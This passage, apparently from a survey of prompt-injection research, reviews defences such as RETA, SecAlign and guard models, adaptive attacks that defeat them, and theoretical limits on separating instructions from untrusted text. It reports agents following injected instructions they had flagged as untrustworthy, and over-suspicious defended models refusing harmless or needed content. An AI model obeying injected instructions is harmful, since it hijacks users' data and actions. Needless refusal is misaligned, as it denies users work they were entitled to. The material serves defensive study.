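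RETA, which He and colleagues published in June 2026, focuses on indirect injection. In its first stage, an attacker model writes injections against an undefended agent and is rewarded both for succeeding and for using a strategy unlike those in a growing catalogue. The second stage trains the defended agent on the successful injections, with separate rewards for not doing the attacker's task, for completing the user's task, and for its written reasoning. Before each tool call, that reasoning should identify any attempt to redirect the agent in the latest tool result and check that the planned call follows from the user's request alone.

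The training tasks covered shopping, the code-hosting service GitHub and daily life. The researchers tested the result on AgentDojo's Slack, banking, workspace and travel tasks, using six adaptive attacks. Three of them (TAP, Strategy and Genetic Search) search for better wording, and the other three (AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith) train an attacker model. None had access to the agent's weights. These are the averages over the six attacks:

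| Defence | Qwen3-4B: attack succeeded | Qwen3-4B: user's task completed | Llama 3.1 8B: attack succeeded | Llama 3.1 8B: user's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 47.1% |
| Meta SecAlign (2025), SecAlign's successor | 12.5% | 69.2% | 5.00% | 47.9% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 55.8% | 3.75% | 49.2% |

Each attack ran on only 40 cases per model, which the researchers had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. The two averages for RETA amount to 9 successful attacks in 240 tasks on Llama and 7 in 240 on Qwen. Meta SecAlign allowed 12 on Llama, only three more than RETA. The security gain is much clearer on Qwen, but the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks there with RETA than with Meta SecAlign. Both models are small, so it is unclear how the method would work on a frontier model.

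In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that the injected task was untrustworthy and then called the tool that carried it out. RETA's rewards depend on the quality of the reasoning and the final outcome, but not on whether each action matches the reasoning before it.

### Do models obey the ranking?

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the ranking with conflicts that involve no attacker. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, each in both directions, and ran them on six models from 2024. When given only one requirement, the models met it 74.8 to 90.8 per cent of the time. When the requirements conflicted, the average rate at which they followed the system prompt ranged from 9.6 per cent for a small Qwen model to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o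 mini. The larger GPT-4o averaged 40.8 per cent.

The content of an instruction often mattered more than its rank. For example, all six models preferred lower-case text to capitals. The researchers also tried labelling each requirement and stating which took priority. In the simple conflicts, this raised GPT-4o's obedience from 47.0 to 71.4 per cent when the statement was in the system prompt, and to 75.1 per cent when it was in the user's message, which was supposed to carry less authority. A clear statement of priority therefore had more effect than the system role.

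A model can also score low because it tends to follow the last instruction it reads, which favours the user even if roles have no effect on the model. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, using 41 pairs of conflicting requirements. They measured how often a model followed the system prompt over the user, then put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often it followed the first. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the system role.

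Moving an instruction into the system prompt raised the rate at which Gemma 4 31B followed it by 45 percentage points, the largest increase among the eight open-weight models tested. The same change lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 8B by 29 points. It had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, probably because that model's chat format has no separate system role and the software adds the system text to the user's turn. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect grew with model size. Llama is another example of a model that usually follows the wrong party but contains a signal that a probe can read. Its internal state before it replied predicted which instruction it would follow with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a classifier that knew only the type and style of the conflict.

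These conflicts concern format and style, and a model might be more reliable when handling a payment. *IH-Benchmark* tests newer models on a wider range of conflicts, including limits on tool use and disclosure. Across 32 model configurations, average compliance was 84.6 per cent when the system prompt conflicted with the user and 69.6 per cent when the user's task conflicted with a tool result. Overall scores ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent. Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions better than injected instructions about the language or factual content of their answers. An inbox assistant could therefore refuse to forward the tax documents but still follow an email's instruction to leave an invoice out of a summary.

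### What the examples teach

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to recognise attacks or only the features that attacks in the training data happen to share. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and recorded how often the model failed to give a usable answer to each. These are the results for questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge:

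| Model and training | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama figures are weak evidence for the researchers' claim because the Llama prompt put the second question in the data field, and both methods train a model to ignore instructions there. Although the system prompt asked for both answers, a model that ignored the second question was doing roughly what its training rewarded. The Mistral prompt had no such field, so those results do point to a tendency to disregard later text. A further test with five questions per prompt supports this. The original Mistral model answered at a steady rate, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

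The evidence on wording is more mixed. Li and colleagues asked models to classify 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. The original Llama model misclassified 7.1 per cent of them as injections, and the rate rose to 12.4 per cent after StruQ and 15.9 per cent after SecAlign. On Mistral, StruQ raised the rate from 2.7 to 15.0 per cent, but SecAlign lowered it to zero. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 50 per cent in false refusals, comes from a separate guard model, LakeraGuard.

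The study also reports that accuracy on single exam questions fell after training, from an average of 31.6 to 12.8 per cent for Llama with StruQ. The researchers attribute this to unfamiliar topics. But they did not compare these with familiar ones, so the training may instead have made the model worse at reasoning. A developer who measured only the share of attacks blocked would have missed the loss of accuracy.

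### When the user wants the email obeyed

Suppose a school emails the user a form to complete and return, and she tells her assistant to "do what this email asks". The email's instructions are in a tool result, which ranks lowest, but she has the authority to adopt them. An assistant that treats every request in an email as an attack can't help her. RETA's reasoning check also fits this case badly, because the user's sentence alone doesn't say what to send or to whom. He and colleagues examined tasks that RETA had failed to complete and found that the agent sometimes rejected information from tool results that the user's request required, even when nobody had planted an attack.

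Developers can train a model not to refuse legitimate requests out of excessive suspicion, but this slightly reduces its robustness. Guo and colleagues included training tasks that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the higher-ranking instruction describes as not confidential, and counted refusal as a failure. Leaving these tasks out raised average robustness from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but lowered the score for handling such harmless requests from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent and general helpfulness from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

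A balanced training set still cannot determine how much authority the user meant to pass on. If the school, or someone imitating it, also asks in the email for a scan of her passport, her instruction literally covers that too. Both requests come from the same sender in the same message, so marking or ranking the source cannot separate them. The assistant has to guess what she would have wanted, based on words the sender chose.

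### How much safer a trained model is

Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after the training. The attackers earned a bonus for each success and could revise their attacks. They succeeded in 36.2 per cent of 271 tasks before training and 11.7 per cent of 265 tasks afterwards. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent, even though the average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52.

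A reduction of that size is useful to someone who occasionally receives a malicious email. It also means an attacker needs more tries. But if the assistant can send mail without a further check, the mail server will still carry out any harmful call the trained model makes.

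## Do defences hold when attackers adapt?

OpenAI's human attackers sometimes beat GPT-5-Mini even after training gave it a perfect score on the company's internal set of prompt injections. That set was a fixed list of texts, whereas the attackers could read the model's answer, change their wording and try again.

### What a fixed test measures

A fixed test uses a list *A* of attacks that somebody wrote without seeing the defence. The tester runs each attack *a* against the defence *d* and records *s*(*a*, *d*), which is 1 if the attack reaches its goal and 0 if it does not. The success rate is the average:

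fixed rate = (1 / |*A*|) Σ<sub>a∈A</sub> *s*(*a*, *d*)

Someone who wants the user's tax documents has little interest in this average. He needs one email that works, and he can look beyond the list. What matters to him is

max<sub>a∈B</sub> *s*(*a*, *d*)

where *B* contains every text he could find with his time, money and access. The average can be zero while the maximum is one. A developer who trains a model on published attacks may lower the average and leave the maximum where it was.

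Fixed tests are still useful, because many attackers copy existing injections. A few dozen templates accounted for nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. A fixed test can show whether an assistant resists those templates, but not how it would handle new text that an attacker writes for that assistant. Researchers still publish fixed tests, such as *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors that gives its attacker no feedback and leaves adaptive attackers out of its scope.

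### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, ten of them against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All their attackers worked in a loop, proposing some texts, scoring the results, keeping the best and using those to write more. They used four kinds of attacker:

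- A gradient-based attacker uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which tokens to change. It needs access to those internals, and the researchers consider such attacks unreliable on text.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that earns a reward for getting closer to the goal. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each test case, and its weights changed as it learned.
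- A search attacker has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, using comments from a second model.
- Human attackers entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

These are the results for the automated attackers:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | Above 95% |
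| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Above 90% each |
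| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

In the original tests, the reported attack success rate was near zero for most of these defences. With fixed attacks in AgentDojo's simulated tasks, for example, it was as low as 1 per cent for spotlighting and sandwiching, and was 2 per cent for Meta SecAlign.

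The human attackers did better than the automated ones. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the search attacker succeeded in 69 per cent, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. The humans also beat all 40 of the competition's challenges, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. These results combine the efforts of several hundred people, so they don't show what one typical competitor could do. Competitors could also watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, which a stranger sending an email cannot do.

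Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The table therefore shows that successful attacks exist, but an ordinary criminal might not find them. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing one defence with another, because they followed each defence's own test procedure.

Other researchers have also found that defences weaken when attackers adapt. Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* and bypassed each one more than half the time. In tests on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign held up well against fixed attacks but failed up to 50 per cent of the time against adaptive ones.

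Meta SecAlign's 96 per cent is far higher than the 12.5 per cent that He and colleagues recorded for it on the same model, averaged over six adaptive attacks. The two studies used different attackers and test cases, so neither figure is a fixed property of the defence. An adaptive test measures how well one set of attackers did, and a stronger attacker could do better. A low attack success rate therefore justifies some confidence in the defence but places no upper limit on the risk.

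### Can a second model stand guard?

A guard model is a second model that checks inputs, outputs or proposed actions and allows or blocks them. Developers like guards because they can add one without changing the assistant. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are mostly small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

Such a detector gives each text a suspicion score and blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The attacker therefore needs a text that scores below the threshold and still steers the assistant, and he can influence both because he writes the text. Against the detectors, the search attacker received the score after every attempt and could tell whether a change had helped. An outsider would usually get less feedback, though the competitors also produced hundreds of successful attacks on guarded systems.

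Many of the texts that got through resembled routine office procedure. A stricter detector would catch more of them, but it would also block more genuine mail, which is full of procedures. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on web pages. They collected injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, added some from an earlier benchmark, and paired each attacked page with a clean copy. The pairing prevents a detector from scoring well by telling attacked and clean pages apart by subject.

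When the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a detector, it missed 3 to 4 per cent of the attacked pages but flagged 14 to 15 per cent of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 missed at least a fifth of the attacked pages but flagged 4 to 5 per cent of the clean ones. (These miss rates are calculated from the paper's accuracy and false-alarm figures, since half the test pages contained attacks.) The researchers also trained a small detector on such pairs. On HTML pages, it missed about 2 per cent of attacks and flagged 1.35 per cent of clean pages.

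They then tested the detector against an attacker that had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. After a failure, one model analysed the attempt and another rewrote the injection. The detector blocked 94.53 per cent of the original injections. But when it screened pages for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it lowered the adaptive attacker's success rate only from 93.55 to 84.18 per cent. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, which sells a browser agent, so they had no commercial reason to make their detector look weak.

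Using the same model as both assistant and guard doesn't remove the problem, because a model can flag an attack and still follow it. Fifteen models classified pages and, in separate runs, carried out tasks on them. When a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page as an attack in 74 per cent of cases. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap inside a model between holding a signal and acting on it.

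### Defences that lose less

Some defences weaken when attackers adapt but still stop most attacks. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow. Software then matches each instruction against the context and raises an alarm if it came from untrusted text. On a set of web tasks, this cut the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100 to 8.5 per cent on Qwen3-32B, and from 72.6 to 10.9 per cent on gpt-oss-20b. The defence still depends on the model writing an accurate and complete list after reading the attacker's text.

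*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a filter that keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question and drops the rest, without trying to detect attacks. On long documents, with Llama 3.1 70B, fixed attacks succeeded 0.43 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew the method and stayed close to the document's subject succeeded 23.20 per cent of the time, and the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 89 to 65 per cent. A rival detector blocked all of these attacks, but it discarded so much text that the model answered only 23 per cent of the questions. A defence can therefore have a low attack success rate and still make the assistant nearly useless.

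The most optimistic result comes from a guard trained against an adapting attacker. *WARD* (2026) describes two nested loops, in which an attacker looks for texts that get past the current guard and the guard then learns from them. No attacks succeeded in one set of tests, which the paper describes as realistic deployments. Nasr and colleagues agree that this kind of training has given real protection in other areas of machine learning, but only against the types of attack used in training. *WARD*'s own developers ran the tests, and an outside team with a different approach might get a different result.

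### A filter that recorded no leaks

A guard can be a simple check in program code instead of a model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) at Swept AI and the University of Michigan compared such a check with defences that rely on a model. They put three secrets, including a login token, into a system prompt and had an attacker try to extract them through the chat interface. This is direct prompt injection, as when a customer tries to get a shop's assistant to reveal its confidential rules.

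Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both the attacker and the assistant, with its built-in safety filters turned off. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five that came closest to causing a leak and rewrote them for the next round. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, giving 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the assistant's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the system prompt. The researchers treated a score of 0.9 or more as a critical leak.

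| Defence | First critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | Round 9 |
| Code patterns and a guard model that screen the user's messages | Round 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt | Round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | Round 84 |
| A statement that the system prompt has priority | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Filter on the assistant's output | None in 500 rounds |
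| All of these defences together | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

In a preliminary run of 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both ends leaked in only 0.4 per cent of cases, with a worst score of 0.05. The worst score later reached 0.95, at round 277. For every defence that broke, scores stayed near zero for a long stretch and then jumped suddenly. A short test that finds nothing serious is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand a longer attack.

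Deep and colleagues tested an output filter that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. They report zero leaks across 15,000 attacks and conclude that code must enforce security boundaries. That may well be right, but this result is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

The scoring program counts a leak when a reply contains a secret, the assistant's name or a long phrase from the prompt, and the filter blocks replies that contain almost the same text. A score of zero is therefore close to guaranteed if the filter's code works. A reply that disguised a secret could pass the filter and still score zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of future work that both programs miss reworded and encoded text. The attacker chose its messages based on the same scores, so it had no incentive to seek disguised leaks. The experiment shows that the filter stops exact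 copies, but not how often the secrets got out in another form.

The attack counts are also inconsistent. The paper describes three runs of 5,000 attacks for each of the two defences that include the filter, which makes 30,000 attacks, twice the stated total. The rate would be zero with either figure, but the discrepancy makes it unclear what the researchers ran.

The last row of the table contradicts the paper's claim that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke". Without the output filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst score was 0.10. An exact copy of a single secret would have scored 0.30, so none appeared. Combining several weak defences worked much better here than the paper's headline suggests, though this result too misses disguised leaks.

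Deep and colleagues also tested three models with no added defence and their normal safety settings on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached their highest scores within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have taken longer because it defended better or because it attacked less effectively. The study did not test conversations that build up over several messages, or injections hidden in retrieved content such as email.

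Swept AI sells testing of this kind, and the paper's abstract recommends keeping sensitive AI systems internal until tools "like Swept AI" have verified their defences. Its other main recommendation, to keep secrets out of the prompt, costs nothing. A filter for exact text suits a short list of known secrets. The inbox assistant has no such list, because nearly everything in the mailbox is private and the user often wants the assistant to send some of it to someone.

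### How often current models fail

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards and from tests by the security company Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and two VentureBeat articles.

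| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same test with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker, no extra safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same test with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
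| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta), same benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% |

Attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat also reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, with no extra safeguards. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that attacks through a graphical interface often succeeded. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability that someone will break into a real system.

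Opus 5 shows a clear improvement on the indirect injection benchmark. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, a US government body. It has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and replaced an older test on which Claude models had almost no room left to improve. Government involvement makes the comparison more credible than an internal one, but Anthropic helped build a test on which its own model did best. The 15 attempts also appear to come from an existing collection of attacks, in which case nobody was revising them specifically to defeat Opus 5.

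Chen and colleagues did revise the attacks, and two of the models they tested were also in the benchmark. Within 15 attempts on the benchmark, 5.9 per cent of attackers succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 30.66 per cent within 64 adaptive attempts in *BrowseSafe++*. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 20.8 and 65.23 per cent. The tasks differed, and the larger number of attempts could by itself account for much of the increase. They did not run the adaptive attacker against Opus 5, or against GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026.

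The attacker's goal also made a large difference. The adaptive attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 40.57 per cent of tasks when the goal was to change the agent's answer, but in only 7.90 per cent when it was to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43 and 28.52 per cent. An attacker would therefore find it easier to make the inbox assistant leave an invoice out of a summary than to make it send a message.

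### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77 per cent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, and the errors run in both directions. For Opus 4.5, starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. The likely reason is that targets differ. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible to hijack, and an attempt on any of the others succeeds 2 per cent of the time. The average is 1 per cent per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in

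½ × (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) ≈ 43%

of tasks, and not 63 per cent. Most of the later attempts go to tasks that were never going to fail. Repeating a similar text also adds little, especially at temperature zero.

An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect, because his later attempts are better than his first. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the first attempt was always the original injection from the benchmark. The middle column below is the formula's prediction for 64 attempts as good as the first:

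| Model | First attempt | Predicted for 64 attempts | Measured within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked about equally safe on the first attempt, and safer than Sonnet 5. After 64 attempts, Sonnet 5 was by far the safest of the five models. A developer who ranked the models by their resistance to fixed attacks would have got the order wrong. The formula is a useful warning that small rates add up, but it can't replace testing with as many attempts as a real attacker might make.

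### Is a low enough rate as good as a boundary?

Opus 5's results make it a serious objection that a model could be secure enough without being perfect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. Other security systems also tolerate some risk. Banks operate with some fraud, and encryption relies on an attacker being very unlikely to guess the key.

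Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those users will meet, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. And they aren't a random sample, because a real attacker looks for a scenario that the tests left out.

In June, Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) described a public challenge to attack an email assistant running on Opus 4.6. The assistant had a file of secrets, and its prompt contained rules against obeying emails. Strangers made about 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Willison took this as a sign that the laboratories' training makes attacks much harder, which it probably is. Yet attackers hijacked the same model through a graphical interface in 17.8 per cent of single attempts. The two tests involved different attackers and tasks, and neither rate would have predicted the other.

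The chance of guessing an encryption key can be calculated from its length. A random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>, regardless of who makes it or how many guesses have already failed. Nobody can calculate a language model's failure rate this way. It has to be measured against particular attackers, and it can rise as soon as someone finds a better attack. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish a defence that would take more computing power than exists to break from one that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day.

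The failed attempts counted in the rate may also never reach the victim. An attacker can open his own account with the same assistant, fail hundreds of times there unnoticed, and send the victim only the email that worked. He can then send it to the product's other users, since they all rely on the same model. At Opus 5's benchmark rate of 0.2 per cent, one malicious email sent to each of a million users would succeed against about 2,000 assistants.

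Whether 2,000 failures are acceptable depends on what the assistants can do. A rate of 0.2 per cent is probably good enough if the worst outcome is an email in the wrong folder, which a user can move back, but she can't recover tax documents that the assistant has sent to a stranger. Anthropic has reported that an adaptive adversary succeeded 1 per cent of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". Willison was impressed by the 6,000 failed attacks, but still advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

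## Is a reliable boundary inside the model impossible?

Attackers who could revise their texts beat most of the defences that researchers have tested in this way, but such tests cover particular models and particular attackers. Since 2025 several papers have tried to go further and prove that some kinds of protection cannot exist. Their conclusions are easy to confuse, because they bear on three separate claims:

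- No current model contains a reliable boundary between instructions and untrusted text.
- No model of the current design can contain one, however well its developers train it.
- No general-purpose model of any design can contain one.

Attack rates are good evidence for the claim about current models, but the other two claims need an argument about what is possible. Researchers don't treat it as settled whether a reliable boundary inside the model is possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data, "if attainable", among the field's open problems.

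### A theorem about shared representations

In June 2026 Pant, Lohani and Kumar published what they present as a proof for the current design, in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. It concerns a security property that they call Semantic-Faithful Control. Let *s* be the developer's instructions, *u* an untrusted text, and *Y*(*s* ‖ *u*) the probabilities that the model gives to its possible actions after reading both. The function Π keeps only the outputs that control something, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. The property holds if, for every *s*, *u* and *u*′,

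*u* ≡ *u*′ ⟹ Π *Y*(*s* ‖ *u*) = Π *Y*(*s* ‖ *u*′)

where ≡ means that two texts have the same content for the task. Suppose an email exists in plain English, in Base64, and in English with a string of meaningless characters at the end. The probability that the assistant calls the mail tool must be exactly the same for all three.

This property differs from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that forwarded tax documents to every stranger who asked, however they worded the request, would have the property. An assistant whose chance of refusing fell from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent when the sender changed the encoding would lack it, but would be far safer. So even a sound proof that no model can have the property would not show that an attacker can hijack every model.

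The argument begins with how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal vectors. Let *P*(*z*) be the probability that trusted text produces the vector *z*, and *Q*(*z*) the probability that untrusted text does. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ<sub>z</sub> |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|

It is 0 if the two sources produce every vector equally often and 1 if they never produce the same vector. The best possible detector attributes each vector to whichever source produces it more often. If half the vectors come from each source, its error rate is

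*P*<sub>e</sub> = ½(1 − TV)

For example, suppose there are only two possible vectors. Trusted text produces the first 99.5 per cent of the time, and untrusted text produces it 0.5 per cent of the time. The distance is ½(0.99 + 0.99) = 0.99, so the lowest error any detector can achieve from these vectors is ½(1 − 0.99) = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. The lowest possible error is zero only when the distance is 1.

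Untrusted text affects the outputs that control actions, because the model attends to that text when generating them. Developers can train a model on only finitely many texts, but a single request can be worded and encoded in endlessly many ways, so good behaviour on the training texts does not guarantee good behaviour on other texts. Pant and colleagues conclude in their theorem that no mechanism inside the shared computation can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control.

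### Gaps in the proof

The error formula is a standard result in statistics. The open question is whether the distance is below 1. Pant and colleagues prove that it is only for the vectors that enter the first layer, where "send" has the same vector whoever wrote it. Between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on how the software split the text. Deeper in the model, each vector also reflects the tokens that came before it, and Pant and colleagues assume overlap there without proving it.

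The architecture does not obviously force that overlap. A reserved marker precedes every tool result, so a word in an email always follows different tokens than the same word in the system prompt. A network could in principle map the two occurrences to separate regions. Pant and colleagues object that an attacker can forge such markers, but well-written software prevents that.

They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 texts from each source. They measured maximum mean discrepancy instead of total variation distance, and it came to between 0.61 and 0.91 in the five layers they examined. Two groups of vectors can lie close together without sharing a single vector, so these figures don't establish overlap. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured is better evidence, but their linear probes could have missed a difference, and results from four trained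 models cannot prove that every model must behave the same way.

Even a real error of 0.5 per cent would be a poor measure of harm, because the formula describes single vectors from typical text. A model that mistook the word "Thursday" in an email for the developer's would probably behave no worse as a result. The average might also understate the danger, since an attacker can search for text that the model gets wrong. Pant and colleagues give a version of the bound for such an attacker, but they describe the claim that the error grows with the attacker's budget as an "empirical expectation", not a proved result.

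The final step has a larger gap. The premises establish that training examples cannot guarantee the model's behaviour on a new text, but the conclusion is that the property fails on that text. Passing a thousand tests doesn't guarantee that a sorting program will sort the next list correctly. The program may still sort every list correctly, and a programmer may be able to prove that by reading the code. Nobody knows how to do the same with the weights of a large model, but that doesn't prove the model must fail.

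In the paper's experiment, two small models faced five kinds of attack and refused every time. The refusals changed in length and wording, but the researchers accept that this is not a violation under their strict definition. For real violations, they cite Zou and colleagues (2023), who found meaningless strings that made models comply with requests they had otherwise refused. That finding is evidence about the models Zou and colleagues tested.

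A narrower theorem in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) is easier to accept. It covers systems where instructions and untrusted text reach the model in one stream, and only the tokens and the model's own computation determine what counts as a command. In such a system, training alone cannot provide a deterministic guarantee. A trained model might still happen to behave well, and the theorem does not apply once a trusted component outside the model verifies where each text came from.

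### Architectures that might enforce separation

Pant and colleagues exclude several designs from their theorem:

- separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, which interact only through a restricted interface;
- attention masks that keep untrusted text out of the computation that controls actions;
- labels of origin that no user can write and that survive every layer;
- a policy engine outside the model that decides on tool calls, routing and memory.

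They name *ASIDE* as an early example of such labels. But *ASIDE*'s guarantee covers only the input to the first layer, so its label probably does not survive in the way they require.

A newer design repeats the signal in every layer. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, have the application label each token as coming from the operator, the assistant's own earlier output, the user or an outside source. Their model adds a learned number *b* to the attention calculation:

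*w*<sub>ij</sub> ∝ exp( *q*<sub>i</sub>·*k*<sub>j</sub> / √*d* + *b*(*r*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub>) )

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> and *r*<sub>j</sub> are the origins of the two tokens. Training makes *b* strongly negative when the assistant's own tokens attend to outside text. A sender cannot change the origin labels, which is an advantage over marks in the prompt.

The label is secure, but its effect is a matter of degree. If *b* were −3, an email's tokens would have about a twentieth of their usual weight relative to the user's. A sender whose words matched the query *q* closely enough could offset this reduction. Only an infinitely negative *b* would remove the email's direct influence, and the assistant could then hardly summarise it. Zhang and colleagues report near-zero attack success on four sets of indirect injections, and say the model withstood attackers who could see its weights.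 The designers ran these tests themselves, and outsiders have broken many defences that did well in their own designers' tests.

*Heads of Security* (2026) describes a related method that learns a gate for each attention calculation in a layer. Each gate shifts weight between trusted and untrusted tokens. The method is intended for outside content that should serve only as data, so it does not cover the case of the user who tells her assistant to follow the instructions in a school's email.

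A hard mask would be a full boundary. If every path from an email to the choice of tool had a weight of exactly zero, no wording in the email could affect that choice, and an engineer could verify this without understanding the learned weights. But the mask would also stop legitimate emails from affecting the choice, such as one from a colleague moving a meeting to four o'clock. To allow this, the designer would have to add a narrow channel for the new time, and a sender could still put a false time into it.

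### The Defense Trilemma

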